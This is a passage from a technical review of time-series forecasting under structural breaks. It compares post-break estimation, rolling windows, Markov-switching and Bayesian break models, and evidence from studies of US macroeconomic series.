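| Own coefficient 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.630 | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.666 | 0.847 |
| Own coefficient 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.464 | 0.469 | 0.554 | 0.824 |
| Coefficient on $x$ 1 to 1.5 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.902 |
| Coefficient on $x$ 1 to 2 | 0.487 | 0.488 | 0.493 | 0.546 | 0.745 |
| Own 0.9 to 0.7 and $x$ 1 to 2 | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.596 | 0.778 |
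| Noise standard deviation 1 to 4 | 1.104 | 1.017 | 1.033 | 1.039 | 1.005 |
| Noise standard deviation 1 to 0.5 | 1.006 | 1.004 | 1.026 | 1.017 | 1.001 |

When the coefficient on $x$ changed slightly, averages that don't use a break date gave the most accurate forecasts. The equal-weighted average was best when the break came halfway or three quarters of the way through the sample, and the average weighted by inverse MSFE was best when it came early. When the coefficient on the series' own lag changed slightly, cross-validation was slightly more accurate than the other methods if the break came early or halfway through.

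For large breaks, the best methods were post-break estimation and cross-validation restricted by an estimated date. When only the noise changed, the full-sample forecast was best or nearly tied for best. The dated inverse-MSFE average was nearly as good, mainly because the break test usually found no break and the average then stayed close to the full-sample forecast.

Even the small breaks made splitting worthwhile because they had a large effect on the forecast. The second series has a standard deviation of 2.3, so a change of 0.5 in its coefficient typically moves the forecast by more than one innovation standard deviation. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that the full sample is best after small mean shifts in a persistent series.

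The position of the break affected the ranking. When the coefficient on $x$ doubled after observation 75, the post-break forecast had a relative MSFE of 0.400, compared with about 0.56 for both cross-validation and the equal average. Cross-validation did worse because all its candidate windows included data from before the break. With 200 observations, post-break estimation also overtook the equal average for the small change in that coefficient when the break came halfway through the sample (0.795 against 0.807) or late (0.704 against 0.764). The advantage of averaging after small breaks therefore depended on a short sample.

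For large changes after observation 75, the estimated date averaged 62. Runs in which the procedure found no break appear to count as a date of zero, so this average probably exaggerates how early a typical estimate was. With 200 observations and a break at 100, the average was between 98 and 99. The early dates did little harm to the forecasts. When the coefficient on $x$ doubled after observation 75, knowing the true date would have lowered the relative MSFE only from 0.400 to 0.369.

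Pesaran and Timmermann also tested a method that uses the estimated date and size of the break to choose how many pre-break observations to keep. After most coefficient changes, it did slightly worse than discarding all pre-break data. In the experiment with the large fall in the own coefficient halfway through the sample, its relative MSFE was 0.500, against 0.486 for the forecast from post-break data alone. As with optimal weights, estimation errors outweighed the small theoretical gain.

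### Rolling windows and gradual change

A rolling window contains the latest $R$ observations, with $R$ fixed. When a new observation arrives, the forecaster drops the oldest one. This method suits parameters that drift, because under drift no single past date separates useful data from misleading data.

If the mean of a series with noise variance $\sigma^2$ rises steadily by a total of $c$ over $T$ observations, the average of the last $R$ values adds approximately

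$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \left(\frac{cR}{2T}\right)^2$$

to the MSFE. The best window is therefore $R = (2\sigma^2T^2/c^2)^{1/3}$. With $\sigma = c = 1$, this is about 27 observations out of 100, or 126 out of 1,000. With 100 observations, the best window adds 0.055 and the full sample adds 0.26.

Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014; final version 2017), in *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*, prove that the best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ in regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. The theory covers autoregressions, since predictors can include lagged values of the series, but it excludes unit roots.

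The formula can't be used directly because the speed of the drift is unknown. Inoue and colleagues instead compare each window's forecast with a reference forecast that allows for drift:

1. Test whether the parameters are constant. If the test does not reject constancy, use the full sample.
2. If it does, choose a preliminary window by cross-validation.
3. Within that window, fit a regression whose coefficients follow straight lines over time, and use their values at the end of the sample for the reference forecast.
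4. Among the candidate rolling windows, choose the one whose ordinary forecast is closest to the reference forecast.

The reference forecast has less bias under smooth change because it extrapolates the drift to the end of the sample. But it is noisy, and the forecast from an unsuitable window may match it by chance.

*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) extends this method to forecasts based on factors, a few estimated series that summarize the common movements of many others. The weights that link the factors to the individual series may also change, so the window affects both the estimated factors and the forecasting equation. The table shows root mean squared forecast errors relative to those from the full sample, based on 1,000 simulations of 100 series with 100 observations each.

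| Parameters | Inoue and colleagues' method | Djogbenou's method | Window chosen with true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| One sudden change halfway | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Smooth change | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Both methods worked well after a sudden change, although the theory behind them assumes smooth change. But the changes were very large. In the sudden case, the coefficient on the factor rose from 1 to 3 and the constant from 1 to 5, with an innovation variance of 1. The experiment provides little evidence about small breaks, or about ARIMA models, which have no factors to estimate.

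The method in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* forecasts from the longest window that is still compatible with recent data. To test a candidate window, it takes each shorter window, resamples the observations with replacement many times, re-estimates the parameters each time, and records how much worse the new estimates fit the original data than the window's own estimates do. The 90th percentile of these losses is the threshold for that window. The candidate is compatible if, in every shorter window, its estimates fit worse than that window's own estimates by no more than the threshold.

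For a constant mean, the threshold for a reference window of $i$ observations is roughly $2.7\sigma^2/i$. In the 100-observation example, the full sample fails the comparison with the last 40 observations if the two averages differ by more than 0.26, which corresponds to an estimated shift of 0.43. When the candidate window is much longer than the reference window, a single comparison rejects a suitable candidate about 10 percent of the time. The full procedure makes many comparisons, so it may discard useful data more often.

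The method estimated the 95th percentile of financial losses well in simulations of 2,000 independent observations with one or two breaks. The table shows mean squared errors relative to the true percentile.

| Breaks | Adaptive window | Last 250 observations | Last 750 | Full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean shift | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.125 |
| Two mean shifts | 0.059 | 0.156 | 0.393 | 0.503 |
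| Two shifts in mean and variance | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.143 | 0.287 |

The shifts were at least one standard deviation of the noise, and most were larger. For autocorrelated data, the method resamples blocks of neighbouring observations to preserve their dependence.

### Breaks after the forecast origin

All the methods described so far assume that current conditions will continue over the forecast horizon. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann dropped this assumption in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006). In their Bayesian model, further breaks may occur, and each regime's parameters come from a common distribution. Past segments show how often breaks happen and how much regimes tend to differ.

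A simple version for a changing mean shows how this works. Let $p$ be the probability of a break in each period, and let new means come from a distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The probability of no break over the next $h$ periods is $q_h = (1-p)^h$. If the current mean is $\mu$, the forecast and its error variance are

$$\hat y_{T+h} = q_h\mu + (1-q_h)m, \qquad \sigma^2 + (1-q_h)\tau^2 + q_h(1-q_h)(\mu-m)^2 .$$

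With $p = 0.02$, $\mu = 12$, $m = 10$, $\tau = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the one-step forecast is 11.96, close to the forecast of 12 without future breaks. The twelve-step forecast is 11.57, and its error standard deviation is 1.6 instead of 1. Allowing for future breaks therefore matters mainly for long horizons and for prediction intervals.

Besides dating the last break, this model uses old segments to pull the estimated mean of a short last segment towards $m$. If regime means typically differ little ($\tau = 0.5$) and the last segment has five observations, the segment's own average gets a weight of 0.56 and $m$ gets 0.44. The weakness is that a history with four segments contains only four regimes and three breaks, so the forecaster's prior assumptions about $p$, $m$ and $\tau$ strongly influence the result.

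### Markov switching

Markov-switching models, which James Hamilton introduced to the study of business cycles in 1989, assume that a series moves between a small number of regimes and can return to earlier ones. The multiple-break model can be seen as a chain that only moves forward, so each break starts a new regime. In a Markov-switching model, a second recession can share the parameters of the first, so data from both help estimate them.

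Suppose a series has a mean of 10 in a low regime and 12 in a high one, with a noise variance of 1. The low regime continues into the next period with probability 0.95 and the high regime with probability 0.90. Before the latest observation arrives, the probability of the high regime is 0.2. The model then makes a forecast in three steps:

1. The new observation is 12.5, which is about 20 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one. This raises the probability of the high regime to 0.83.
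2. The probability of being in the high regime next period is $0.83 \times 0.90 + 0.17 \times 0.05$, or about 0.76.
3. The forecast is $0.76 \times 12 + 0.24 \times 10 = 11.5$.

The model responds to a single observation because it already has parameter estimates for the high regime. A piecewise model would need enough new data to detect the break and estimate the new mean.

Pesaran and Timmermann's experiments with two breaks show that old data can be useful when an earlier regime returns. With 100 observations, the own coefficient moved from 0.9 to 0.7 and back to 0.9 in one experiment, and from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 in another. The best method that didn't require the break dates lowered the MSFE by 7 percent in the first case and by 47 percent in the second. In the first case, two thirds of the sample came from the current regime, so discarding old data helped less. None of the tested methods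 could remove only the middle segment, which is roughly what a Markov-switching model is designed to do.

If the latest regime has not occurred before, a Markov-switching model has to assign it to the earlier regime it most resembles, and the forecasts will be biased until the forecaster adds another regime. The transition probabilities are also hard to estimate, because their precision depends on the number of switches, not the number of observations. A series of 500 observations with four switches between a low and a high regime contains only two moves from low to high.

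## Evidence from real time series

Simulations can show how well a method handles a break of a given size, but not how often such breaks occur in practice. To find out whether splitting a series reduces prediction error, forecasters have to compare methods on real data, and the result depends considerably on how they run the comparison.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of splitting against a single model meets four conditions:

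- At each forecast origin, the analyst estimates the number and dates of the breaks using only data up to that origin.
- The rival is a well-specified ARIMA model, which the analyst refits at every origin.
- The comparison covers many origins.
- The analyst tests whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

Comparison with a weak benchmark can greatly exaggerate the benefit of splitting the sample. In the earlier example with a jump of three standard deviations halfway through the sample, knowing the new regime lowers the MSFE by 18 percent compared with a refitted global AR(1), but by 75 percent compared with a model that kept its pre-break parameters.

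The number of forecast origins matters because two sensible models usually make very similar errors. The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, divides the average difference in squared errors by its standard error. If both models' errors are normal with a variance of about 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.62. It then takes about 620 independent forecasts for a 5 percent difference in MSFE to reach two standard errors, and about 40 for a 20 percent difference.

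### How hindsight flatters a split

Researchers can easily violate the first condition by accident if they search for breaks once in the full record and then compute forecasts for dates inside it.

Suppose the mean of a series with noise variance 1 rises by 1 after observation 60. An analyst who knows this date from the full record can discard the old data immediately. Over the first ten forecast origins after the break, the post-break average has a mean MSFE of 1.29, compared with 1.86 for the average of all past observations. A forecaster working at the time could not have relied on that gain, because the statistic in Andrews's test takes about 11 new observations to reach its critical value after a shift of this size.

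Using later data to find a break can make splitting look useful even when nothing has changed. Suppose 100 observations have a constant mean and variance 1, but by chance the last 40 average 0.61 more than the first 60. That difference is just enough for the test to report a break after observation 60 in the full record. If the analyst then uses this break to forecast observation 81 from the earlier data, the expected squared error is about 1.05 using the average of observations 61 to 80 and about 1.20 using the average of all 80, so splitting seems to reduce the error by 12 percent.

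This gain is spurious, because observations 81 to 100 helped determine the break date. With only the first 80 observations, the test statistic would typically be about 6, below the critical value of 8.85, and the forecaster would have kept the single model. On new data from the same process, the split forecast would be about 4 percent worse than the single model's.

### Widespread instability, small gains

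Stock and Watson (1996), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series for parameter changes and compared sixteen forecasting models on them. In the working-paper version, Stock and Watson (1994) fitted an autoregression with six lags to each series, using data from 1959 to 1993. A test for a single break at an unknown date rejected constant parameters at the 5 percent level for half of the series, including every interest rate and inflation series.

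Rejection rates varied by test. A test for slowly drifting coefficients rejected constancy for only 20 percent of the series. Tests based on cumulative forecast errors, which mainly detect intercept shifts, rarely rejected it, and Stock and Watson conclude that such shifts are not a major feature of these data. Most of the series were growth rates or changes, so a one-time jump in the original level would appear in them as a single unusual value.

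The forecasting experiment paired each series with every other one as a possible predictor, which gave 5,700 pairs. Some models kept their coefficients fixed, some were refitted to all past data at each forecast origin, some used rolling windows, and some let the coefficients drift as random walks. In 57 percent of the pairs, a model with fixed coefficients or one refitted to all past data had the lowest one-month-ahead error. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients were best in only 10 percent of the pairs, and their gains in those pairs were typically small.

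Refitting was still a worthwhile precaution, because in a small fraction of cases models with fixed coefficients forecast quite poorly, while refitted models and those with drifting coefficients did well.

These results show that a significant stability test is weak evidence that an adaptive model will forecast better. They provide less evidence about piecewise models, because none of the sixteen models split the sample at an estimated break. The 5,700 pairs are also far from independent, since each series appears in 150 of them.

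### Split and unsplit autoregressions compared

In *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015) did include piecewise models. They used 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. Forecasts began in 1980, which gave about 127 quarterly or 381 monthly origins per series, and they re-estimated every model, including its breaks, at each origin. The study therefore meets the first and third conditions, although, like most such studies, it used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time.

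Two of the methods were piecewise autoregressions. One was the Bayesian model of Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann. The other, based on work by Koop and Potter, centres each regime's parameters on those of the previous regime instead of on a common average. Other break models let the coefficients change at irregular dates or drift in every period. The competing models were autoregressions fitted to all past data or to rolling windows, and a model with a drifting mean.

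Bauwens and colleagues fitted the piecewise models to the full sample and found at least one break in about three quarters of the series. The results depended on how often a series was measured, and the M2 money stock, capacity utilization and consumer credit had breaks in monthly data but none in quarterly data. The innovation variance usually changed more than the other parameters. For the growth of industrial production, one piecewise model estimated a break in 1983, when the variance fell from 0.17 to 0.05 and the autoregressive coefficient rose from 0.52 to 0.70. A change in variance does not bias point forecasts, so modeling many of these breaks could do little to reduce the MSFE.

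For each series, Bauwens and colleagues then compared the best break model with the best model without breaks, using the root mean squared error (RMSE).

| Data and horizon | Series in which a break model was best | Average RMSE gap in favour of the best break model |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1 quarter | 85% | 1.3% |
| Quarterly, 4 quarters | 80% | 1.9% |
| Monthly, 1 month | 67% | 0.7% |
| Monthly, 12 months | 67% | 0.9% |

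The percentages in the middle column exaggerate the advantage of break models because there were ten of them, compared with seven other models for quarterly data and nine for monthly data. If all the models were equally good and their errors independent, a break model would come first in 59 percent of the quarterly series and 53 percent of the monthly ones. A forecaster also can't know in advance which of the ten will do best. No single method was consistently best, and Bauwens and colleagues recommend developing a suitable model for each series instead of relying on an automatic procedure.

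They describe the average gaps as statistically insignificant, but their test is too cautious. For quarterly one-step forecasts, they divide the average gap of −1.34 percent by the standard deviation across series, 1.69, and get −0.79. They should divide by the standard error of the average, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{39}$ and would give about −5 if the series were independent. Output, income and employment move together, so the appropriate figure is closer to zero than −5, but −0.79 does not show that the gap is due to chance. The bigger problem is that the comparison chooses the best model in each group after the forecast errors are known.

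Comparing two models chosen in advance avoids this problem. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) list every model's errors. The table shows the number of series in which the piecewise autoregression of Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann had a lower, equal or higher RMSE compared with an autoregression with the same number of lags fitted to all past data. "Equal" means that the two RMSEs match to the three digits or decimal places given in the draft.

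| Data, horizon and lags | Piecewise lower | Equal | Piecewise higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1 quarter, AR(1) | 17 | 7 | 15 |
| Quarterly, 1 quarter, AR(4) | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| Quarterly, 4 quarters, AR(1) | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| Monthly, 1 month, AR(1) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Monthly, 12 months, AR(1) | 9 | 3 | 9 |

The piecewise and single models forecast about equally well. For the quarterly AR(1) one step ahead, the piecewise model's RMSE was 0.5 percent lower on average. Individual results ranged from 16 percent lower for real exports to 10 percent higher for the ten-year interest rate. Most gaps were much smaller than these and could easily be noise. With 127 origins and the error correlation assumed earlier, even a 5 percent gap in RMSE, or about 10 percent in MSFE, is only 1.8 standard errors.

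In the same comparison, the piecewise AR(1) had a lower one-step error than the unsplit one more often for series in growth rates or changes than for undifferenced series. Ten of the quarterly series were undifferenced, including four interest rates, unemployment and capacity utilization. The piecewise model had a lower error for only one of these ten and a higher error for seven. For the 29 series in growth rates or changes, it had a lower error for 16 and a higher error for eight.

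Small-sample bias may explain part of this. Many of the undifferenced series are very persistent, with a full-sample coefficient of about 0.98 for unemployment and the ten-year rate. When the coefficient is that high, estimates from short segments tend to be too low. But the pattern itself comes from sorting one set of results after the fact, so it needs confirmation on other data.

Splitting helped most where the unsplit model failed badly. For the monthly change in banks' non-borrowed reserves, where several of the models estimated a break in late 2007, the unsplit AR(1) had a twelve-month RMSE of 3.98, compared with 0.336 for the piecewise model. The turmoil in the series had probably pushed the unsplit model's coefficient above 1, which makes forecasts explode at long horizons. Counting how often each model wins gives this case the same weight as one where the errors differ by 1 percent.

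Estimating where to cut the data also usually worked better than always keeping the same number of years. One quarter ahead, the piecewise AR(1) had a lower RMSE than an AR(1) fitted to the latest ten years in 26 of the 39 series and a higher RMSE in 12.

The ranking changed when Bauwens and colleagues judged the whole predicted distribution by the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Models without breaks were best in roughly 80 percent of the quarterly series and nearly all of the monthly ones, and rolling windows did particularly well. This is surprising because the variance changed most. They attribute at least part of the result to the spread of the predicted distributions. They also note that their piecewise models forced the coefficients and the variance to change on the same dates, whereas some series seemed to need separate breaks.

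### Whether to act on a detected break

Boot and Pick studied the narrower question of whether a forecaster should act on a significant test for a break. They made one-step forecasts of 130 monthly US series from July 1970 to October 2015. For each forecast, they fitted an AR(1) and an AR(6) to the latest 120 months, allowing only the constant to change. They used the post-break constant if a test was significant at the 5 percent level and ignored the break otherwise.

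Boot and Pick compared Andrews's test with their own, stricter test of whether splitting reduces the MSFE. The table includes results for 240-month windows from their online appendix.

| | AR(1) | AR(6) |
|---|---|---|
| **120-month windows** | | |
| Andrews's test reports a break | 21.9% | 11.4% |
| Boot and Pick's test reports a break | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Reduction in MSFE from using their test | 5.2% | 7.1% |
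| **240-month windows** | | |
| Andrews's test reports a break | 18.3% | 8.6% |
| Boot and Pick's test reports a break | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Reduction in MSFE from using their test | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The reductions cover only the windows in which at least one test found a break. The forecasts are identical in all other windows, so with 120-month windows the gain over the whole period is only about 1 percent for either model. Boot and Pick give no significance test for the difference in accuracy.

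These figures compare two rules for deciding when to split the series. Neither the paper nor the appendix reports the forecast error without any splits, so the 5.2 percent does not measure a gain over a single model.

The design still allows an indirect conclusion about not splitting. Since only the constant can change, both tests compute the same statistic and estimate the same break date, but Boot and Pick's has a higher critical value. The two forecasts therefore differ only when the statistic lies between the two critical values, where the forecaster splits under Andrews's test but not under Boot and Pick's.

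With the AR(1), this happened in about half of the windows in which Andrews's test reported a break. If these windows account for the whole reduction of 5.2 percent, ignoring the break lowered their MSFE by roughly 10 percent, and the same calculation gives about 10 percent for the AR(6). So the unsplit forecast was better for breaks that were significant but not very large. For larger breaks both rules split, and the data do not show whether splitting helped.

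The stricter test helped most for interest and exchange rates, lowering the MSFE by 12 percent with the AR(1) and 15 percent with the AR(6). Some employment and consumption series had a break relevant to forecasting in up to 70 percent of the AR(1) windows, while prices and stock market series had hardly any. From 1985 to 2008, Andrews's test usually found many more breaks than the stricter test. After the 2008 financial crisis, the two tests briefly gave similar results because the break was recent and large.

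The AR(6) results also show why the rival model should be well specified. Andrews's test detected only about half as many breaks with six lags as with one. Some of the apparent shifts in the AR(1) were probably dynamics that one lag could not capture.

The choice of window mattered at least as much as the choice of test. In the appendix, Boot and Pick replaced the post-break window with one chosen by the method of Inoue, Jin and Rossi. This lowered the MSFE of the AR(1) by 8.4 percent when they used Andrews's test to detect breaks, and by 10.2 percent when they used the stricter test. Averaging the post-break and full-window forecasts with estimated weights reduced the MSFE by only 1.7 percent with Andrews's test. This fits the earlier simulations, in which estimation error offset much of the theoretical gain from optimal weights.

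Even the "full-window" forecast in this study used only ten or twenty years of data. That window excluded the oldest regimes, so the forecast was already more adaptive than one from a global model. Splitting the data may help more when a forecaster would otherwise use the whole history.

### US output and the 2020 pandemic

Perron argued that US output follows a trend with occasional breaks, which raised the question of whether such a trend also forecasts better than a unit-root model. Abdikhadir (2025), in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis*, tests this on data that include the pandemic. The model combines connected straight lines, a seasonal pattern and an ARMA process for the deviations from them. Like the earlier models with slope terms, it has the same dynamics in every regime, and only the slope changes at a break.

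Abdikhadir fitted the model to the logarithm of quarterly real GDP from 2002 to early 2025 and chose five breaks.

| Period | Estimated growth per quarter |
|---|---|
| To 2008 Q1 | 0.75% |
| 2008 Q2 to 2009 Q1 | −1.53% |
| 2009 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 0.59% |
| 2020 Q1 to 2020 Q2 | −3.29% |
| 2020 Q3 to 2020 Q4 | 3.83% |
| From 2021 Q1 | 0.72% |

The dates match the financial crisis and the pandemic, but 2020 may not have begun a new regime. The collapse and the rebound nearly cancelled out, leaving output at the end of 2020 about 1.3 percent below the 2009 to 2019 trend. At the estimated growth rates, output returned to that trend by the middle of 2023. Growth since 2021 is 0.13 percentage points per quarter higher than before the pandemic, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors. A single trend from 2009 with a few terms for the unusual quarters of 2020 might therefore forecast about as well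 as the piecewise model.

The forecasting test covered four quarters from a single origin. The piecewise trend, automatic exponential smoothing and the Theta method, which is closely related to exponential smoothing, gave accurate and almost identical forecasts. Automatic ARIMA forecasts were too low, perhaps partly because a drift estimated from the whole period averages recessions with normal growth. The estimated lines imply average growth of about 0.54 percent per quarter. A one-year-ahead forecast using that rate would be about 0.7 percent below one based on the latest segment.

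This is very weak evidence for splitting the series. Abdikhadir shows the GDP forecasts in a chart without giving their errors, and four consecutive errors from one origin are too few for a meaningful test. Choosing the number of breaks also involved judgement, since one rule gave two, another gave six, and the final model had five. Exponential smoothing produced practically the same forecast without estimating any breaks.

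Bauwens and colleagues tested forecasts of GDP growth from many more origins, although their results end in 2011. One quarter ahead, the piecewise AR(1) had an RMSE of 0.719, compared with 0.730 for the unsplit AR(1). Four quarters ahead, the figures were 0.754 and 0.761. Both models forecast growth rates, so they allow shocks to the level of GDP to last, as Perron's opponents argued they can. Allowing for breaks lowered the error by 1 to 1.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

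Abdikhadir also compared the piecewise trend with standard methods on 72 monthly series from a 2016 forecasting competition. The piecewise trend had an average mean absolute scaled error of 0.820, compared with 0.841 for exponential smoothing and 0.929 for an ARIMA model with seasonal terms. ARIMA had a slightly lower average percentage error, at 11.70 compared with 11.79 for the piecewise trend.

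The study again used only one origin per series and did not test the difference. Forty-eight of the 72 series were artificial, and some of those were generated as straight lines with breaks, as the model assumes. Abdikhadir gives this match as the main reason for the model's success. The other 24 series came from banking, but the results combine them with the artificial ones and so do not show how the method performed on real data.

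### Autoregressions and full ARIMA models

Nearly all of this evidence is about pure autoregressions.

| Study | What can change | Rival without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and Watson | Coefficients drift, or the window rolls | Autoregression, fixed or refitted |
| Bauwens and colleagues | All parameters of an AR(1) or AR(4) | AR(1) or AR(4) fitted to all past data |
| Boot and Pick | The constant of an AR(1) or AR(6) | The same model fitted to 120 or 240 months |
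| Abdikhadir | The slope of a trend with ARMA errors | Automatic ARIMA and other methods |

None of these studies fits a separate ARIMA model, with its own orders and moving average terms, to each segment. The results for autoregressions may also apply to such models when a few lags can approximate the moving average part. When they cannot, forecasts from separate ARIMA models are likely to be less accurate than those in the tables, because fitting each segment separately adds the estimation and order-selection errors described earlier. None of the large studies measures these errors.

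Most of the competing models are autoregressions with a fixed mean, rather than models such as the ARIMA(0,1,1) that adapt to a level shift without a break date. When a comparison leaves out such models, readers may credit splitting the series with gains that differencing would also have achieved.

Bauwens and colleagues tested one model whose results hint at how an adaptive alternative to piecewise models would do. It is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model in the form of a drifting mean plus noise, except that the variances of the noise and of the changes in the mean can both shift over time. It has no autoregressive terms, which is a disadvantage at short horizons. It had a lower RMSE than the piecewise AR(1) in only eight of the 39 series one quarter ahead, but in 16 four quarters ahead, including real GDP growth (0.743 compared with 0.754).
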